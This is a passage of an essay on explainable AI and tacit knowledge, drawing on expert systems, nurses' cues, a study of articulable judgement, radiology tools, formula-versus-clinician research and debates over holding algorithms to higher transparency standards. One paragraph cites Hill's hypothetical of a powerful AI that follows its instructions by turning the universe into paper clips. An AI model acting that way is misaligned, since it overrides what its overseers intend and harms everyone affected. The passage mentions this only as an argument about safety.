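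The comparison is also a little unfair to the chatbot. The score treats a pending result as normal, while the chatbot treats it as unknown, which is more accurate and perhaps safer. And if Dancy is right, a good judge should often say "it depends on the overall picture." But that is a poor answer to Dana's last question, because she had specified the whole picture and changed only one thing. The chatbot then gave a prediction, which she could test by entering a normal result. A clinic could try all sixteen combinations of the four items, several times each, and post the results.

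Pafla and colleagues say that their criterion is not "linear good, LLM bad", and that larger systems might meet it if people could inspect and edit their intermediate steps. They invented both exchanges, so the example shows what they mean by explainability but isn't evidence of how often real chatbots fall short.

### The waiting room

Their other main example, which has no formula, is a patient called Kai who is waiting at a clinic with ticket 18. The numbers on the screen start in order, with 7 and 9, but then jump to 31, 27 and 44. People ask if the screen is broken, and some go to the desk to argue. An AI assistant displays the message "Triage override applied", with reasons such as "stronger symptoms" and "higher risk". The arguments continue, because people want to know who decides what is serious and whether their tickets still mean anything.

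Then Mae, the senior clerk, comes out and announces that there has been a bus accident. The next two calls will be emergencies, and then the clinic will go back to ticket order. She points to a banner that will appear during any override to show which ticket comes next, and tells people to come to the desk if their symptoms get worse. Ticket 10 comes up on the screen, and everyone sits down again.

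Even if the assistant's reasons were all true, the patients could not tell from them whether the jumps in the numbers came from triage, a fault or favouritism, and they did not know what to do next. Pafla and colleagues conclude that Mae's explanation worked because it repaired the queue, which exists only as long as people keep treating it as one. The explanation revealed nothing about the inside of the system.

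This shows that a true list of factors can be useless to the people who receive it. It doesn't show that statements are the wrong medium, since Mae relied mostly on them. She explained the cause of the delay, the normal rule, the size of the exception and what to do if someone felt worse. She also made a commitment on behalf of the clinic, "After that, we return to ticket order", which is useful only if the speaker can make it true.

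Pafla and colleagues consider the objection that the assistant only needed more context. With a video feed of the waiting room, news of local emergencies and knowledge of how people behave when they wait too long, it could have named the bus accident and said much what Mae said. They agree that such a message might have restored the queue if people had paid attention to it. But they hold that extra context helps only if it lets the system take part in the situation as Mae does. In their view, more text teaches a model what someone like Mae would say, but the model still doesn't act in the waiting room or bear the consequences.

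They compare this to a Mexican wave in a stadium, where participants attend to their neighbours and the timing, and ignore what everyone is wearing. What counts as context depends on the activity, so a complete record of the stadium would not by itself show which details matter.

This reply considerably weakens the case for needing a body. If the assistant could see the room, control the screen and reliably return to ticket order after two calls, it would be doing most of what Mae did, without arms or legs. Being "embodied", in Pafla and colleagues' sense, seems to mean mostly having a dependable role in an activity. Bearing consequences is different, but the clinic can bear them on the assistant's behalf.

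They would also reserve the word "explanation" for things people can use in this way, which seems too strict. If Kai's condition got worse while he waited, he might later want to know why the clinic called ticket 31 before his, and the list of factors that was useless in the waiting room could then be what he needs.

### Acquiring a skill and handing it over

This tradition supports two claims that are easy to confuse: that a machine can't acquire human skills without a human body, and that nobody can convey a skill in words.

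In *Mind Over Machine*, Dreyfus (1986) holds that human-like intelligence would require a body and a society more or less like ours. As a general claim about skill, this now looks wrong. Driverless taxis, which have wheels and sensors instead of feet and eyes, carry passengers through city traffic, where they have to deal with the habits of other drivers. Language models, which have no body, do skilled professional work in programming and mathematics, and can easily explain why a quarrel between a jockey and an owner might affect a race.

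Seymour Papert, an early AI researcher, saw the weakness in this argument long before such systems existed. He wrote in *The Artificial Intelligence of Hubert L. Dreyfus* that Merleau-Ponty's analysis would be relevant to the feasibility of robots only if computers had to conform to crude models of behaviour, which they don't.

These machines learned largely from text and driving records that people with bodies produced, as a defender of Dreyfus could point out. This may explain how a language model can pick out what matters to people without having needs of its own. But it also means that records of embodied life can be enough for a machine. Robots have been slower to acquire manual skills, so some kinds of judgement, such as telling by touch that a baby is limp, may turn out to need a body that can feel and lift.

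The claim about sentences still holds. Engineers gave these machines their skills by training them on examples, not by writing down what drivers and programmers know, which is roughly what the builders of expert systems tried to do. Language models did learn from sentences, but mostly by predicting an enormous number of them, and few of those sentences were instructions for the skill in question.

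The claim needs qualifying, because it depends on who receives the sentences. Anyone could write out the sepsis model's parameters as statements. A doctor who read them all would learn almost nothing about spotting sepsis, but a computer running the same program could use them to spot it as well as the original does. Another hospital could therefore copy the model in a few seconds, but its students would have to stand beside the nurse at the cots to learn her skill.

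## How much is lost when judgement is written down as criteria?

The builders of expert systems in the 1970s turned interviews with doctors and engineers into if-then rules, tried the rules on real cases, and went back to the experts when the rules failed. *The Art of Artificial Intelligence* (Feigenbaum, 1977) described programs that already performed at an expert's level in science and medicine. The best known was MYCIN, a Stanford program that recommended antibiotics for serious infections. In a blind comparison on ten cases of meningitis, outside specialists rated MYCIN's prescriptions acceptable 65% of the time, compared with 62.5% for the best of the Stanford doctors.

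So written rules can be enough for expert performance, at least in a narrow field, but getting them was difficult. Bennett and Engelmore, in *Experience Using EMYCIN*, call this a "well-known and crucial bottleneck", and Tom Gruber's *Knowledge Acquisition* gives it as the main reason why expert systems never became widespread. But Gruber adds that companies could use ordinary databases instead, which were cheaper and much easier to build and maintain. Expert systems therefore failed to spread partly because of their high cost, which is only weak evidence that experts' knowledge can't be stated.

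MYCIN's rules worked, but they depended on knowledge that nobody had written into them, as William Clancey, who worked on the program, explains in *The Epistemology of a Rule-Based Expert System*. One rule was not to give tetracycline to children under eight. The drug settles in growing teeth and bones and can stain the teeth for life. A doctor who knows this may break the rule to save a dying child, but the program had only the rule. Another rule checked that a patient was over 17 before it considered alcoholism, so that the program wouldn't ask about alcoholism in young children. Both reasons are easy to put into a sentence, and the rules left them out only because no one had thought to include them.

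### Cues that nurses had not volunteered

Beth Crandall and Karen Getchell-Reiter showed in 1993 how much more experts can explain about their judgements when they are interviewed about specific cases. They studied 17 experienced neonatal nurses who could often tell that a baby had an infection before the blood tests came back. When asked in general terms how they did it, the nurses could not explain much. The researchers then asked each nurse about particular babies she remembered. They reconstructed the order of events and asked what she had noticed at each point, what she had expected to happen next, and what would have changed her mind.

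In these interviews, the nurses described many cues that they had not volunteered before. Of the 70 cues the researchers collected, 25 appeared nowhere in the medical literature or training materials, and a few were the opposite of the signs of infection in adults. The nurses had been using this knowledge for years and had not stated it mostly because people had asked them the wrong question.

A list of cues still leaves out how to combine them. *A Cognitive Task Analysis of NICU Nurses Patient Assessment Skills* (Miletello, 1995) examines how neonatal nurses detect necrotising enterocolitis, a bowel disease that kills 20–40% of the babies who get it. The early signs are easy to mistake for those of an immature digestive system. Nurses have to watch for cues that mean little on their own but suggest trouble when they occur together, as with the interaction term in the bank's model f. Even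 if a nurse honestly reported every one of these signs, a reader who considered them one at a time might dismiss them all.

Interviews also can't establish which cues a nurse used. She may remember a sign because the baby turned out to be ill, or because the interviewer seemed interested in it.

### Comparing stated criteria with examples

An interviewer can count only the cues that come up. Estimating how much a thorough search for cues misses requires a way to predict people's judgements that doesn't depend on anyone's description of them. Alexander Spangher and colleagues tried this in *Verifiable, Articulable, and Tacit Components of Preference*, published in October 2026. They collected 2.8 million texts and 317 million judgements that people had already made about them, and divided these into 42 tasks. The texts include short stories, jokes, mathematical answers, software changes, news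 articles and scientific papers. The judgements include upvotes, prizes, citations, and editors' decisions to accept or reject.

For each task, they compared up to three models. The program model uses only checks that a computer can run mechanically, such as whether a software change passes its tests. The criteria model adds written criteria, such as "no stumbles read aloud" for a story. A language model reads each text and scores it on every criterion, and a trained model combines the scores. The full model is a language model trained directly on the texts and people's verdicts on them, so it can pick up patterns that nobody has described.

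The researchers ran a long search for criteria, using several algorithms. These gave a language model examples of texts that people had liked and disliked, and prompted it to identify what distinguished them. In some cases, the algorithms repeated this with the texts that the existing criteria got wrong. The researchers also drew on 53,413 criteria that people had written in rubrics, professional guidance and community rules.

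They measured each model's accuracy by its AUC, the chance that it ranks a successful text above an unsuccessful one. Guessing gives 0.5, so they define

articulated share = (AUC of criteria model − 0.5) / (AUC of full model − 0.5)

For upvotes on stories in a Reddit writing forum, the program model scored 0.609, the criteria model 0.665 and the full model 0.792. The articulated share is the criteria model's improvement over 0.5 divided by the full model's, which is 0.165 / 0.292, or about 57%. The articulability gap is the remaining 43% or so. The programs alone captured 37% of the full model's improvement.

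The average shares for 19 of the tasks, by field, were roughly as follows.

| Field | Tasks | Articulated share |
|---|---|---|
| Scientific peer review | 3 | 61% |
| Fiction | 2 | 61% |
| Humour | 3 | 85% |
| Software | 4 | 86% |
| Public comments on regulations | 2 | 86% |
| Mathematics | 4 | 88% |
| Press releases | 1 | 89% |

The figure for humour surprised the researchers, who had expected jokes to be among the hardest things to describe. The share that stated criteria capture also varies a lot within fields. They captured about 92% of what the full model could predict about votes on programming answers, but only 72% of what it could predict about whether a project accepts a software change.

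When the models disagree about which text is best, the full model is usually closer to what people chose. It picked the community's winner 4.4 times as often as the criteria model did for citations of scientific papers, but only 1.4 times as often for accepted answers to mathematics questions.

In one example, both models ranked 22 stories about a necromancer. The criteria model's top story was a scene between a master and an apprentice. Half of it was dialogue, and it got top marks for escalation and payoff and zero for voice. The full model's top story was a first-person account with no dialogue and the reverse scores. Each model ranked the other's top story about tenth.

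### What counts as stating a criterion

These shares are high partly because the language model applying the criteria has already read a great many stories and proofs. One criterion for stories is that "micro-tension keeps pages turning", and one for mathematical answers is a "brief, inevitable, clear argument". Kant's point about rules applies here, because the model still has to judge whether an argument is inevitable. The 88% for mathematics therefore measures how much the criteria convey to a reader who already knows a good deal of mathematics.

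The program model is closer to what words could convey to a reader with no judgement. In humour, programs typically captured about 30% of what the full model could predict, compared with 85% for the written criteria. The criterion "the joke has a misdirection and a reveal" is easy to write, but a program that detects them is much harder to write.

The shares also leave out anything that the full model failed to learn. The model predicted acceptance at a machine-learning conference with an AUC of 0.777, while a random half of each paper's reviewers predicted it with an AUC of 0.881. The comparison is not quite fair, because the reviewers' recommendations feed into the decision. The 61% for peer review is therefore a share of what one fairly small model could predict from the text, and the reviewers' judgement may contain much more.

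### Do more judges make a judgement harder to state?

Spangher and colleagues report that gaps tend to be larger when more people take part in a judgement, with a rank correlation of 0.46 across 28 tasks. They connect this with Collins's idea of collective tacit knowledge. For scientific papers, for example, the articulated share was 64% for selection as a conference highlight, 61% for acceptance and 58% for citations.

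This evidence is fairly weak. The researchers acknowledge in an appendix that the number of judges mostly reflects the kind of judging, since a single person accepts an answer and a crowd votes on a story. For votes, the number of judges can even be what the models have to predict, because a popular story is one that many people upvoted. The kind of text may matter more, since the gap averaged 30% for whole compositions, such as papers, stories and jokes, and 13% for texts with a more practical purpose, such as answers to questions. But the researchers noticed this pattern only after seeing the results.

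Some of what seems impossible to write down as criteria may just be disagreement between groups. In one test, the models predicted which posts the moderators of four Reddit communities would remove. With all four communities together, the criteria model scored 0.606 and the full model 0.889. When the researchers fitted the same criteria to each community separately, the scores rose to between 0.696 and 0.837. Each community's standards were fairly easy to state, but the communities weighted the same criteria differently.

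For citations, part of the gap seems to come from knowledge of other papers in the field. The researchers gave the criteria model a crude memory of how often people had cited similar papers, without adding any criteria, and this closed 46% of the gap. The same change didn't narrow the gap for jokes. A veteran researcher who senses that a paper will be widely cited may therefore be relying on her memory of many other papers, which she could describe individually but not all at once.

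### Is the gap really about judgement?

A full model can also predict verdicts from things unrelated to quality. Early answers to a question may get more votes, and some press releases carry a news agency's formatting. To find such spurious signals, the researchers scrambled the words of each text, because a criterion that still predicts the verdict afterwards must be picking up length or vocabulary. They also checked whether criteria still worked among texts of the same length, period or topic, and had a language model decide whether each feature concerned the work's quality or only its circumstances.

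To test these checks, the researchers added a footnote mark to 55% of popular jokes and 15% of unpopular ones. The checks caught the mark even when the researchers disguised it as a criterion about "typographic closure after the punchline". The checks wrongly flagged none of 112 genuine criteria.

The strictest control removes from the full model's score everything that the known spurious signals can predict. For story upvotes, this lowered the AUC from 0.792 to 0.737, still well above the criteria model's. But the full model stayed ahead in only 3 of the 13 tasks that had this test. The researchers reply that the control also removes real quality, since longer stories may be better. That is a fair reason not to count the other ten tasks as evidence against a gap, but they aren't strong evidence for one.

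Finding more criteria also shrank the gap. When the researchers combined their own criteria with those from other search methods and allowed for some that nobody had found yet, the average gap across 13 tasks fell from 38% to 21%. For the BBC's most-read articles, it disappeared. No experts in these fields wrote criteria for the study, so interviews like those with the neonatal nurses might reduce the average gap further.

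Two people also read texts that the full model rated much higher than the criteria model did, and they often mentioned clear writing, a twist or a new idea. But none of the researchers' attempts to name what the criteria had missed closed much of the gap.

Spangher and colleagues measured the difference between two kinds of model and ruled out some explanations for it. They do not claim to have measured tacit knowledge itself. The difference looks fairly solid for popular fiction and citations. For most of the other tasks, it is still unclear how much of the difference comes from judgement that people share but can't state.

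### Five tools that learned verdicts

The full model had an advantage that many systems lack, because its task was to predict the verdicts themselves. A hospital, by contrast, wants to know whether a patient is ill, and experts' verdicts are only indirect evidence of that.

For *Is AI Ground Truth Really True?*, Lebovitz, Levina and Lifshitz-Assaf spent 11 months in 2019 observing how the radiology department of a large American hospital evaluated five AI tools. The tools outlined brain tumours, estimated children's bone age, classified abnormalities on mammograms and on breast ultrasounds, and picked out urgent chest X-rays. All had good published results. The bone age tool had an AUC of 0.989, and the mammogram tool scored 0.93, which was 0.11 better than radiologists.

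None of the five tools met expectations when the hospital tried them on its own cases. One manager called the brain tumour tool's output "atrocious" because it included half the scalp and missed important parts of the tumour.

The managers, most of whom also worked as radiologists, began to ask where the tools' "ground truth" came from, meaning the labels that developers treat as correct when they train and test a model. For the brain, bone and chest tools, the labels were experts' opinions. When the managers examined one of their own labels for a brain tumour, they found it patchy and disagreed about how to draw it. Several standards existed, and they gave different outlines. A tool that matched such a label perfectly would have learned one expert's outline, which other experts might draw differently.

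The labels also left out how radiologists work. The radiologists who were compared with the mammogram tool had not looked at the patients' earlier scans, because the developers wanted a fair contest. In ordinary practice, failing to look at them would be malpractice. The ultrasound tool used two cropped images and no clinical history.

Lebovitz and colleagues conclude that the tools captured experts' "know-what" but not the know-how they use to deal with uncertainty. This is plausible, but their evidence doesn't rule out simpler explanations. A tool may fail at a new hospital because the scanners, patients or local standards are different. The hospital's own tests mostly used the opinions of one or two radiologists as the correct answers, so some apparent errors may have been the radiologists'. The results for the two breast tools were also disappointing, even though their labels rested at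 least partly on biopsies or pathology, which are much better evidence than an opinion.

Some of the missing know-how was not hard to state either. "Compare the image with earlier ones" is a short instruction, and developers can supply earlier images as inputs. The hospital continued to explore three of the five tools. One manager supported the brain tumour tool despite its errors because she considered the existing way of measuring tumours "horrible".

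### Why a formula can do better than its expert

Psychologists have often found that a simple formula based on what experts state does at least as well as the experts themselves. It should do worse if experts know more than they can state. In 1954, Paul Meehl reviewed about 20 studies that compared clinicians' predictions with statistical ones, on questions such as which prisoners would reoffend and which patients would recover. The formulas did as well or better in almost all of them.

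Lewis Goldberg went further in 1970 by testing formulas that imitated the experts. Twenty-nine clinicians had read the personality test scores of 861 patients and rated whether each was psychotic or neurotic. For each clinician, Goldberg found the weighted sum of test scores that best predicted that clinician's ratings. Although each formula was only a rough copy of a clinician's judgement, most agreed with the patients' actual diagnoses better than the clinician did. The average correlation with the diagnoses was 0.31 for the formulas and 0.28 for the clinicians.

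The explanation is that a formula always gives the same answer to the same scores, whereas people get tired, distracted or influenced by the previous case. Let R be the correlation between an expert's ratings and the formula fitted to them, and let "the rest" be whatever remains of her ratings once the formula's part is subtracted. Then

r(expert) = R × r(formula) + √(1 − R²) × r(rest)

where each r is a correlation with the truth. Suppose that R is 0.8 and the formula's correlation with the truth is 0.5. If the rest is pure noise, the expert's own correlation is 0.8 × 0.5 = 0.4, so the formula does better than the person it imitates.

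But a formula can outperform the expert even if the rest of her judgement contains real knowledge. If the rest has a correlation of 0.1 with the truth, she reaches 0.4 + 0.06 = 0.46, still below the formula's 0.5. She would need a correlation of about 0.17 there to match it. Combining the formula with her unstated knowledge, using the best weights, would give about 0.51. So Goldberg's result shows that much, but not necessarily all, of what his clinicians added was noise.

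Robyn Dawes found in 1979 that even the weights hardly matter. For Goldberg's patients, a formula that gave every test score the same weight did slightly better, at 0.34. In a study of graduate students' grades, people's predictions had an average correlation of 0.33 with the actual grades, compared with 0.50 for formulas imitating those people and 0.60 for equal weights. Somebody still has to choose the inputs and know whether each counts for or against, so the neonatal nurses' 25 unpublished cues are more valuable than any account of how the nurses weighed them.

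Formulas also need inputs that people can record consistently. Spangher and colleagues cite research in which food-safety inspectors applied the same written code to identical conditions and disagreed 60% of the time. Having inspectors review each other's work reduced the disagreement, but adding rules did not. A weighted sum of "hygiene" and "storage" scores would not have helped if the inspectors could not agree on those scores.

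Meehl knew that formulas miss unusual facts. He imagined one that predicts a 90% chance that a professor will go to the cinema tonight. Anyone who knows that the professor has just broken his leg should ignore the prediction. The bank applicant's 15 years as a reliable customer elsewhere may be a fact of this kind. But people think they have found such exceptions too often. Dawes, Meehl and David Faust concluded in a 1989 review that clinicians who are allowed to overrule a formula usually do worse than if they had always followed it.

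These findings are compatible with the articulability gap, because the two lines of research test predictions against different things. Goldberg compared ratings with diagnoses, while Spangher and colleagues mostly tried to predict what people would choose. A prejudice that people share could have helped their full model do that, although random noise could not. If reviewers favour fashionable topics without realising it, a model trained on their decisions will learn the same preference, and the result will look the same as unstated skill. Telling the two apart would require an independent outcome, such as whether a paper's results hold up.

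The success of formulas has also led some people to think AI researchers now rely too much on examples. An essay in Communications of the ACM accepts that nobody could write rules for recognising faces, but argues against learning from data what people can already state. It mentions companies that turn their standard procedures into training data so that a model can learn them, and a paper about learning to solve Rubik's Cube from billions of examples. In such cases, writing the rules down loses very little.

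### When describing something changes the judgement

A description can leave something out, and the act of describing can also interfere with the judgement itself. In 1990, Jonathan Schooler and Tonya Engstler-Schooler showed people a video of a staged bank robbery. Some then described the robber, while others listed American states and their capitals. Those who had described him were 25% worse at picking him out of a line-up. Psychologists call this verbal overshadowing.

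Schooler (2014) admits that the effect has sometimes been hard to replicate. Alogna, Attaya and colleagues (2014), in *Registered Replication Report*, repeated the experiment at many laboratories with a plan fixed in advance. People who described the robber immediately after the video were only 4% less likely to choose him than people who had not described him, but those who waited 20 minutes to describe him were 16% less likely. The effect is real but smaller than it first seemed, and depends heavily on timing.

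The cause of this effect is less clear. The robber was in every line-up, so people who had described him may have remembered his face less well, or they may only have become more reluctant to choose anyone. Most people also have little practice in describing faces, while a nurse describes sick babies every day and may suffer less from doing so.

If a hospital requires nurses to fill in a list of criteria before raising an alarm, it could get slightly different alarms than if it asks for their reasons afterwards. In the example, the nurse had already ordered the tests when the doctor asked her why.

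## Are human decision-makers any more transparent?

When a doctor asks a nurse why she ordered some tests, he assumes her answer will describe how she actually decided. Polanyi thought that people know more than they can tell. Psychologists have since gathered evidence that people also sincerely give reasons that had little to do with what they did. If so, asking machines to explain themselves as well as people do may be a low standard.

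### Reasons that people make up

The psychologists Nisbett and Wilson set out the classic evidence in *Telling More Than We Can Know* (1977). In one study, they asked 52 passers-by which of four identical pairs of nylon stockings was the best quality. People chose the far-right pair almost four times as often as the far-left pair. When interviewers asked why, nobody mentioned position, and virtually everyone denied that it could have mattered. Any difference in quality that people cited was imaginary, because the pairs were identical.

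In another study, 81 students memorised word pairs such as "ocean-moon" and later answered questions such as one asking them to name a detergent, where the expected answer was "Tide". On average, learning a relevant pair doubled the proportion who gave the expected answer, from 10% to 20%. Nearly all the students could remember the pairs, but they almost never gave them as a reason for their answers, and instead said things like "My mother uses Tide."

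People also credit things that had no effect. Nisbett and Wilson describe a 1931 experiment by Norman Maier, who asked people to tie together two cords that hung too far apart to reach at once. The hardest solution was to swing one cord like a pendulum. When people got stuck, Maier casually set a cord in motion, and they typically found the answer within 45 seconds. Fewer than a third mentioned this hint. Some had also seen him twirl a weight on a cord, which he had found to be no help. All of them said that the twirling weight had helped and the swinging cord had not.

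People who only read descriptions of such experiments made much the same mistakes as the participants. Nisbett and Wilson therefore think that participants judged which causes were plausible, rather than observing the causes of their behaviour. Someone who says he enjoyed a party because he liked the people there may have asked himself why people enjoy parties, then checked that the people he most dislikes weren't there. On this theory, people are right about their reasons when the real cause is one they would expect. The nurse would be fairly reliable about the influence of the boy's colour, but less so about that of the baby who nearly died last month.

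Nisbett and Wilson are careful about how much this proves. They chose situations in which they expected people to be wrong, and some shoppers may have denied the effect of position to avoid looking silly. A stated reason can be true even if the speaker leaves out another cause. If a word pair raises the number of students who say "Tide" from 10 to 20 in 100, about half of those 20 would have said it anyway, and some may well have thought of it because of their mothers.

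*Telling Just What We Know* (2025) objects that the stocking study tests whether people know what caused their decisions, whereas introspection is about the process of deciding. A shopper may know that she compared the pairs and settled on the last one. This objection may successfully defend introspection, but it doesn't help someone who wants to know what caused a bank to refuse him.

Experiments on "choice blindness" are harder to dismiss. *How Something Can Be Said About Telling More Than We Can Know* (Johansson, Hall and colleagues, 2006) builds on studies in which people chose the more attractive of two photographed faces. The experimenter then used sleight of hand to give them the other photograph and asked why they had chosen it. Most people didn't notice the switch and sincerely explained a choice they had not made. A participant could praise the smile of a woman he had just rejected.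 Choosing between strangers' faces matters much less than sentencing a defendant, but the result shows that a fluent, sincere reason is weak evidence of what caused a decision.

### Do people understand judges better than algorithms?

Even if people can't see into their own minds very well, they tend to think they understand other people's decisions. In *The Human Black-Box*, Bonezzi, Ostinelli and Melzner tested this in three online experiments with about 400 people each. Participants considered how either a person or an algorithm estimates a defendant's risk of reoffending, evaluates job applicants' video interviews, or diagnoses a disease from MRI scans. Half rated their understanding straight away, from 1 (none) to 7 (complete), and the other half rated it after explaining in detail how the decision-maker worked.

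| Decision-maker | Rating without explaining first | Rating after explaining |
|---|---|---|
| Judge | 5.35 | 3.22 |
| Algorithm for reoffending | 3.96 | 3.03 |
| Recruiter | 5.92 | 3.74 |
| Algorithm for job interviews | 4.15 | 2.94 |
| Radiologist | 4.69 | 2.94 |
| Algorithm for MRI scans | 3.17 | 2.61 |

People initially thought they understood the judge much better than the algorithm, but trying to explain the judge's reasoning reduced the difference from 1.39 points to 0.19.

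Bonezzi and colleagues think this happens partly because people imagine how they would decide and assume that a judge does the same. In another experiment, they told some participants that ordinary people are good at estimating the risk of reoffending and others that ordinary people are bad at it. In the first group, having to explain lowered ratings by 1.38 points for the judge and 0.72 for the algorithm. In the second group, ratings for the judge fell by only 0.48, so the illusion had been much smaller. Asking people to describe how they differed from a radiologist also shrank the illusion.

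However, these experiments measured participants' confidence and didn't check whether their explanations were accurate. The recruiter also still scored 0.80 points higher than the algorithm after people had tried to explain both. Some of that gap may reflect real understanding. *Defending explicability as a principle for the ethics of artificial intelligence* argues that people know many of the social norms behind human decisions, which makes those decisions easier to understand even if the decision-maker gives no reasons. For example, someone who has never read a sentencing guideline can still guess that judges are harsher on repeat offenders.

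### The case against a double standard

In *Transparency in Algorithmic and Human Decision-Making* (2018), Zerilli, Knott and colleagues argue that critics hold algorithms to a standard that people have never met. They quote a researcher who thinks that human credit checkers are more likely to approve a loan for a well-groomed young applicant than for an unshaven one. Judges have to give reasons, but they may first decide what would be fair and then search for a precedent to support it. Appeal courts are also reluctant to overturn a trial judge's view of whether a witness was credible.

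Zerilli and colleagues borrow a distinction from the philosopher Daniel Dennett, who thinks we can explain behaviour in terms of physics, design, or beliefs and desires. He calls the last of these the "intentional stance". Suppose Mary stays at home on Saturday night because she overspent last week and is saving for a house. This explains her behaviour well without mentioning her brain. Zerilli and colleagues think official decisions have the same form but involve more beliefs, so explanations at this level should be enough for algorithms too.

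In practice, they have in mind the kinds of explanation that XAI already offers. In one of their examples, a driver learns that she would have qualified for the cheapest car insurance if 10% or less of her driving had been at night. They support a right to explanation but disagree with a House of Lords committee, which said in a 2018 report that no AI system should make decisions with a substantial impact on someone's life unless it can give a "full and satisfactory explanation" of them. Human decision-makers can't give such explanations either, and the rule might keep out systems that make better decisions than people do.

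The comparison is fair, but it doesn't show which standard to change. If a bank discovers that its staff favour well-dressed applicants, it could raise its standards for staff instead of lowering them for software. Zerilli and colleagues think standards should depend on the stakes and not on who is deciding, which is compatible with demanding more of both.

They also concede that a double standard would probably be justified if AI became much more accurate and less discriminatory than people, because regulators could then insist on the best that the technology can do. Bonezzi and colleagues conclude almost the opposite, that it could harm society to demand more transparency from algorithms that are more accurate than people. The Psychologist points out that their conclusion depends on evidence that the algorithms are more accurate in hiring, healthcare and punishment.

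Whether AI should meet a stricter standard of transparency than people also depends on how much accuracy would be lost. Readable models are often about as accurate as opaque ones on data in tables, so a stricter standard there would sacrifice little. But if a hospital had to replace an accurate scan-reading model with a less accurate one that could explain itself, more patients would be misdiagnosed.

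### Faulty sensors and meaningless pixels

In *Algorithmic and human decision making*, Günther and Kasirzadeh (2021) describe two kinds of situation in which they think algorithms should meet a higher standard than people.

Explaining a system's behavior by its beliefs and aims doesn't help when the fault is in its design. In October 2018, a Boeing 737 Max operated by Lion Air crashed, killing 189 people. A sensor had sent the stability system a false reading of the plane's angle, and the system pushed the nose down. We could say that the system "believed" the nose was too high and "wanted" to lower it, but to prevent another crash, engineers had to know that the design relied too heavily on a single sensor.

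Günther and Kasirzadeh accept that people sometimes need explanations of this kind too. If a neurological disorder makes someone shout obscenities, looking for her reasons would be misleading. But engineers can usually examine and change a program's design, while people can do little to examine or change a brain. Günther and Kasirzadeh conclude that we are more responsible for what algorithms do and should demand more of them.

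This is a good argument for letting auditors inspect the design. It doesn't follow that an applicant the bank turns down needs a design-level explanation, and Zerilli and colleagues were mostly concerned with what explanations such people should receive.

Software is also much easier to experiment on, because an auditor can rerun a loan model thousands of times without the earlier runs affecting the later ones. Researchers test recruiters by sending out matching applications under different names, but this reveals more about how recruiters treat groups than about why a recruiter rejected a particular candidate. Günther and Kasirzadeh add in a footnote that people have a right to privacy that machines lack. These differences seem to be the best reason to demand more transparency from software, since inspecting a person in the same way would be impossible or wrong.

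Their other situation is a "proper" black box, whose workings do not correspond to any beliefs we could describe. They imagine a neural network that looks for dogs in photographs. It takes in 1,200 pixel values and combines some of them into a feature such as

x₁⁷ × (1/x₂³) × x₄ × ∛x₅

The counterfactual "If pixel x₂ had been blue, the network might have detected a dog" could be true, but nobody could turn it into a reason for thinking that there is a dog in the picture. Günther and Kasirzadeh conclude that we have to explain such a network at the level of its design.

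This argument is weaker, because people can't fully say how they recognise a dog either, just as they can't with the faces in Polanyi's example. "Four legs and a tail" would also describe a cat. The formula is part of a design-level explanation and doesn't make the network easier to understand. The argument does show that Zerilli and colleagues can't assume that reasons in terms of beliefs are available for every system, but not that a fuller technical description would be a good substitute.

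### Are hidden human processes safer?

Hill, in *Against the Double Standard Argument in AI Ethics*, is willing to grant that opaque AI is as transparent as people are. But he denies that this makes it a mistake to demand more transparency from AI, because what remains hidden may be more dangerous in a machine. Human thought evolved slowly and works in roughly the same way in everyone, so people have a good idea of how it can go wrong. AI systems change quickly and learn from very different data with different goals.

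Hill's most dramatic example is a powerful AI that follows its instructions by turning the universe into paper clips, which no human official would do. He also worries that algorithms will produce new forms of racism and new ways to hide them. If new kinds of human appeared as quickly as new AI systems and were as indifferent to our concerns as AI might be, we should not trust them with decisions either. So Hill thinks there is no double standard, because the same test applies to humans and AI, which is how stable, uniform and safe their hidden processes are.

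Ribeiro and colleagues' newsgroup classifier is a small example of what Hill has in mind. It used the word "Posting" as a sign of atheism, and it is hard to imagine a human reader making that mistake. But he offers no measurements, and he may be too generous to people. The food-safety inspectors disagreed 60% of the time, and familiar prejudices have done enormous harm.

His argument also affects what sort of transparency to ask for. If the danger lies in an unfamiliar process, a plausible reason in terms of beliefs and aims could make things worse by hiding that process. It would be more useful to test the system in many situations and, where possible, examine its internal workings.

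### Institutions that check reasons

The philosopher Jocelyn Maclure replies differently, in an argument Peters summarises in a paper discussed below. Individuals may be poor judges of their own motives, but they rarely make important public decisions alone. Their reasoning is subject to professional norms and to scrutiny by colleagues and courts, which can correct some of its faults. *Metarules, Judgment and the Algorithmic Future of Financial Regulation in the UK* gives the example of a solicitor. Clients often follow her advice without hearing all the reasons for it, but she has to be ready to justify it if they ask.

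Zerilli and colleagues doubt that these checks work as well as people hope. Research suggests that prejudicial publicity affects judges as well as juries. They also cite a 1978 study in which people tried to jump the queue for a photocopier. Those who asked to go first "because I have to make copies" succeeded more often than those who gave no reason, although everyone in the queue had to make copies. Zerilli and colleagues admit that people queuing for a photocopier are not a high-level committee. The study is also weak evidence about courts, where an opposing lawyer's job includes noticing empty reasons.

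A more serious limit is that institutions mostly check whether a stated reason justifies a decision. They rarely check whether it explains the decision, meaning whether it was the actual cause, and largely have to take that on trust. An appeal court can overturn a sentence if the judge misread the law, but it is much less likely to find out that she disliked the defendant's manner and then found a respectable argument for the sentence she wanted.

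Institutions can check the justification for an algorithm's decision too. Muralidharan and Savulescu (2026) argue in *All you need is…. justification* that understanding why an algorithm's decision is correct does more for fairness and contestability than transparency does. Da Silva, replying to Maclure, thinks public bodies can test whether medical AI is accurate and safe without requiring it to be explainable in any strong sense. Whether public institutions owe people more than this is a separate dispute about accountability.

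### Stating a reason as making a commitment

Peters (2022), in *Explainable AI lacks regulative reasons*, accepts the evidence that people make up reasons but thinks it leaves out what they do next. When someone states a reason, she commits herself to acting on it, and other people will criticise her if she doesn't. Suppose a recruiter says she rejected a candidate for lack of relevant experience. If she then hires someone with even less, her colleagues will want to know why. To avoid this, she has to make her later decisions fit her stated reason. So even if the reason was false when she gave it, it now helps determine what she does.

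In one follow-up study of choice blindness, researchers asked participants to choose between the same faces again. Those who had received the wrong photograph now chose the face they had first rejected and then defended. In another study, people rated political statements, and researchers misled some of them about which view they had supported. Many accepted the false feedback, and their attitudes were still changed a week later, especially if they had given reasons for that view.

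LIME and similar tools differ because one program makes the decision and another produces the explanation, and the explanation has no effect on the next decision. Suppose a tool reports that a model predicted reoffending because of a prisoner's age, when the model really used ethnicity. The tool can go on making the same mistake until a programmer notices. Peters also sees a risk of deception. People are used to speakers who try to act consistently with the reasons they give, so they may trust a machine's explanations for the same reason, without realising that nothing makes its later decisions consistent with them.

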